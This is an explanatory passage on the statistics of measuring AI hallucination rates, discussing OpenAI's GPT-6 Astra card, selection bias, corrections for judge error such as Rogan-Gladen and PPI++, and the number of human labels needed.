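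OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a test of the model on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. OpenAI measured how often an answer contained any error and how often it repeated the one the user had reported. It found substantially fewer errors than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that the absolute rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The hallucination section doesn't report how often the checker agreed with people, or any correction for the checker's mistakes.

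Selecting difficult conversations raises the base rate of errors, so false alarms distort the result less. But it introduces a bias that neither Rogan-Gladen nor PPI removes. If conversations are selected because earlier models got something wrong, those models are likely to look worse than a new model of equal accuracy, which might make its mistakes elsewhere. This applies most clearly to the second measure, since an earlier model is already known to have made the reported error.

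Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI performed its evaluations. Fiedler's reporting checklist would address part of this complaint. It includes whether the results are corrected, the size and source of the calibration set, the judge's two error rates, and an interval, along with the uncertainties it covers.

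Other published figures come from questions with known answers. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has separate sections on factual hallucinations, multilingual factual hallucinations and false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an independent guide to the card, lists question sets such as SimpleQA Verified among the tests. Comparing a short answer with a reference answer is easier than checking an open-ended claim on the web, so a grader should make fewer mistakes. But the results are less informative about long answers, where a writer chooses which claims to make.

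Correcting a very low error rate would take many human labels. To estimate a rate of 0.8% to within 0.2 percentage points without the checker, reviewers would have to label about 7,600 randomly chosen claims. With PPI++ and a checker that missed 20% of errors but wrongly flagged only 0.2% of true claims, they would still need to label about 3,000. To show that 0.8% is a real improvement on 1.1%, a laboratory would need samples of roughly this size for each model.
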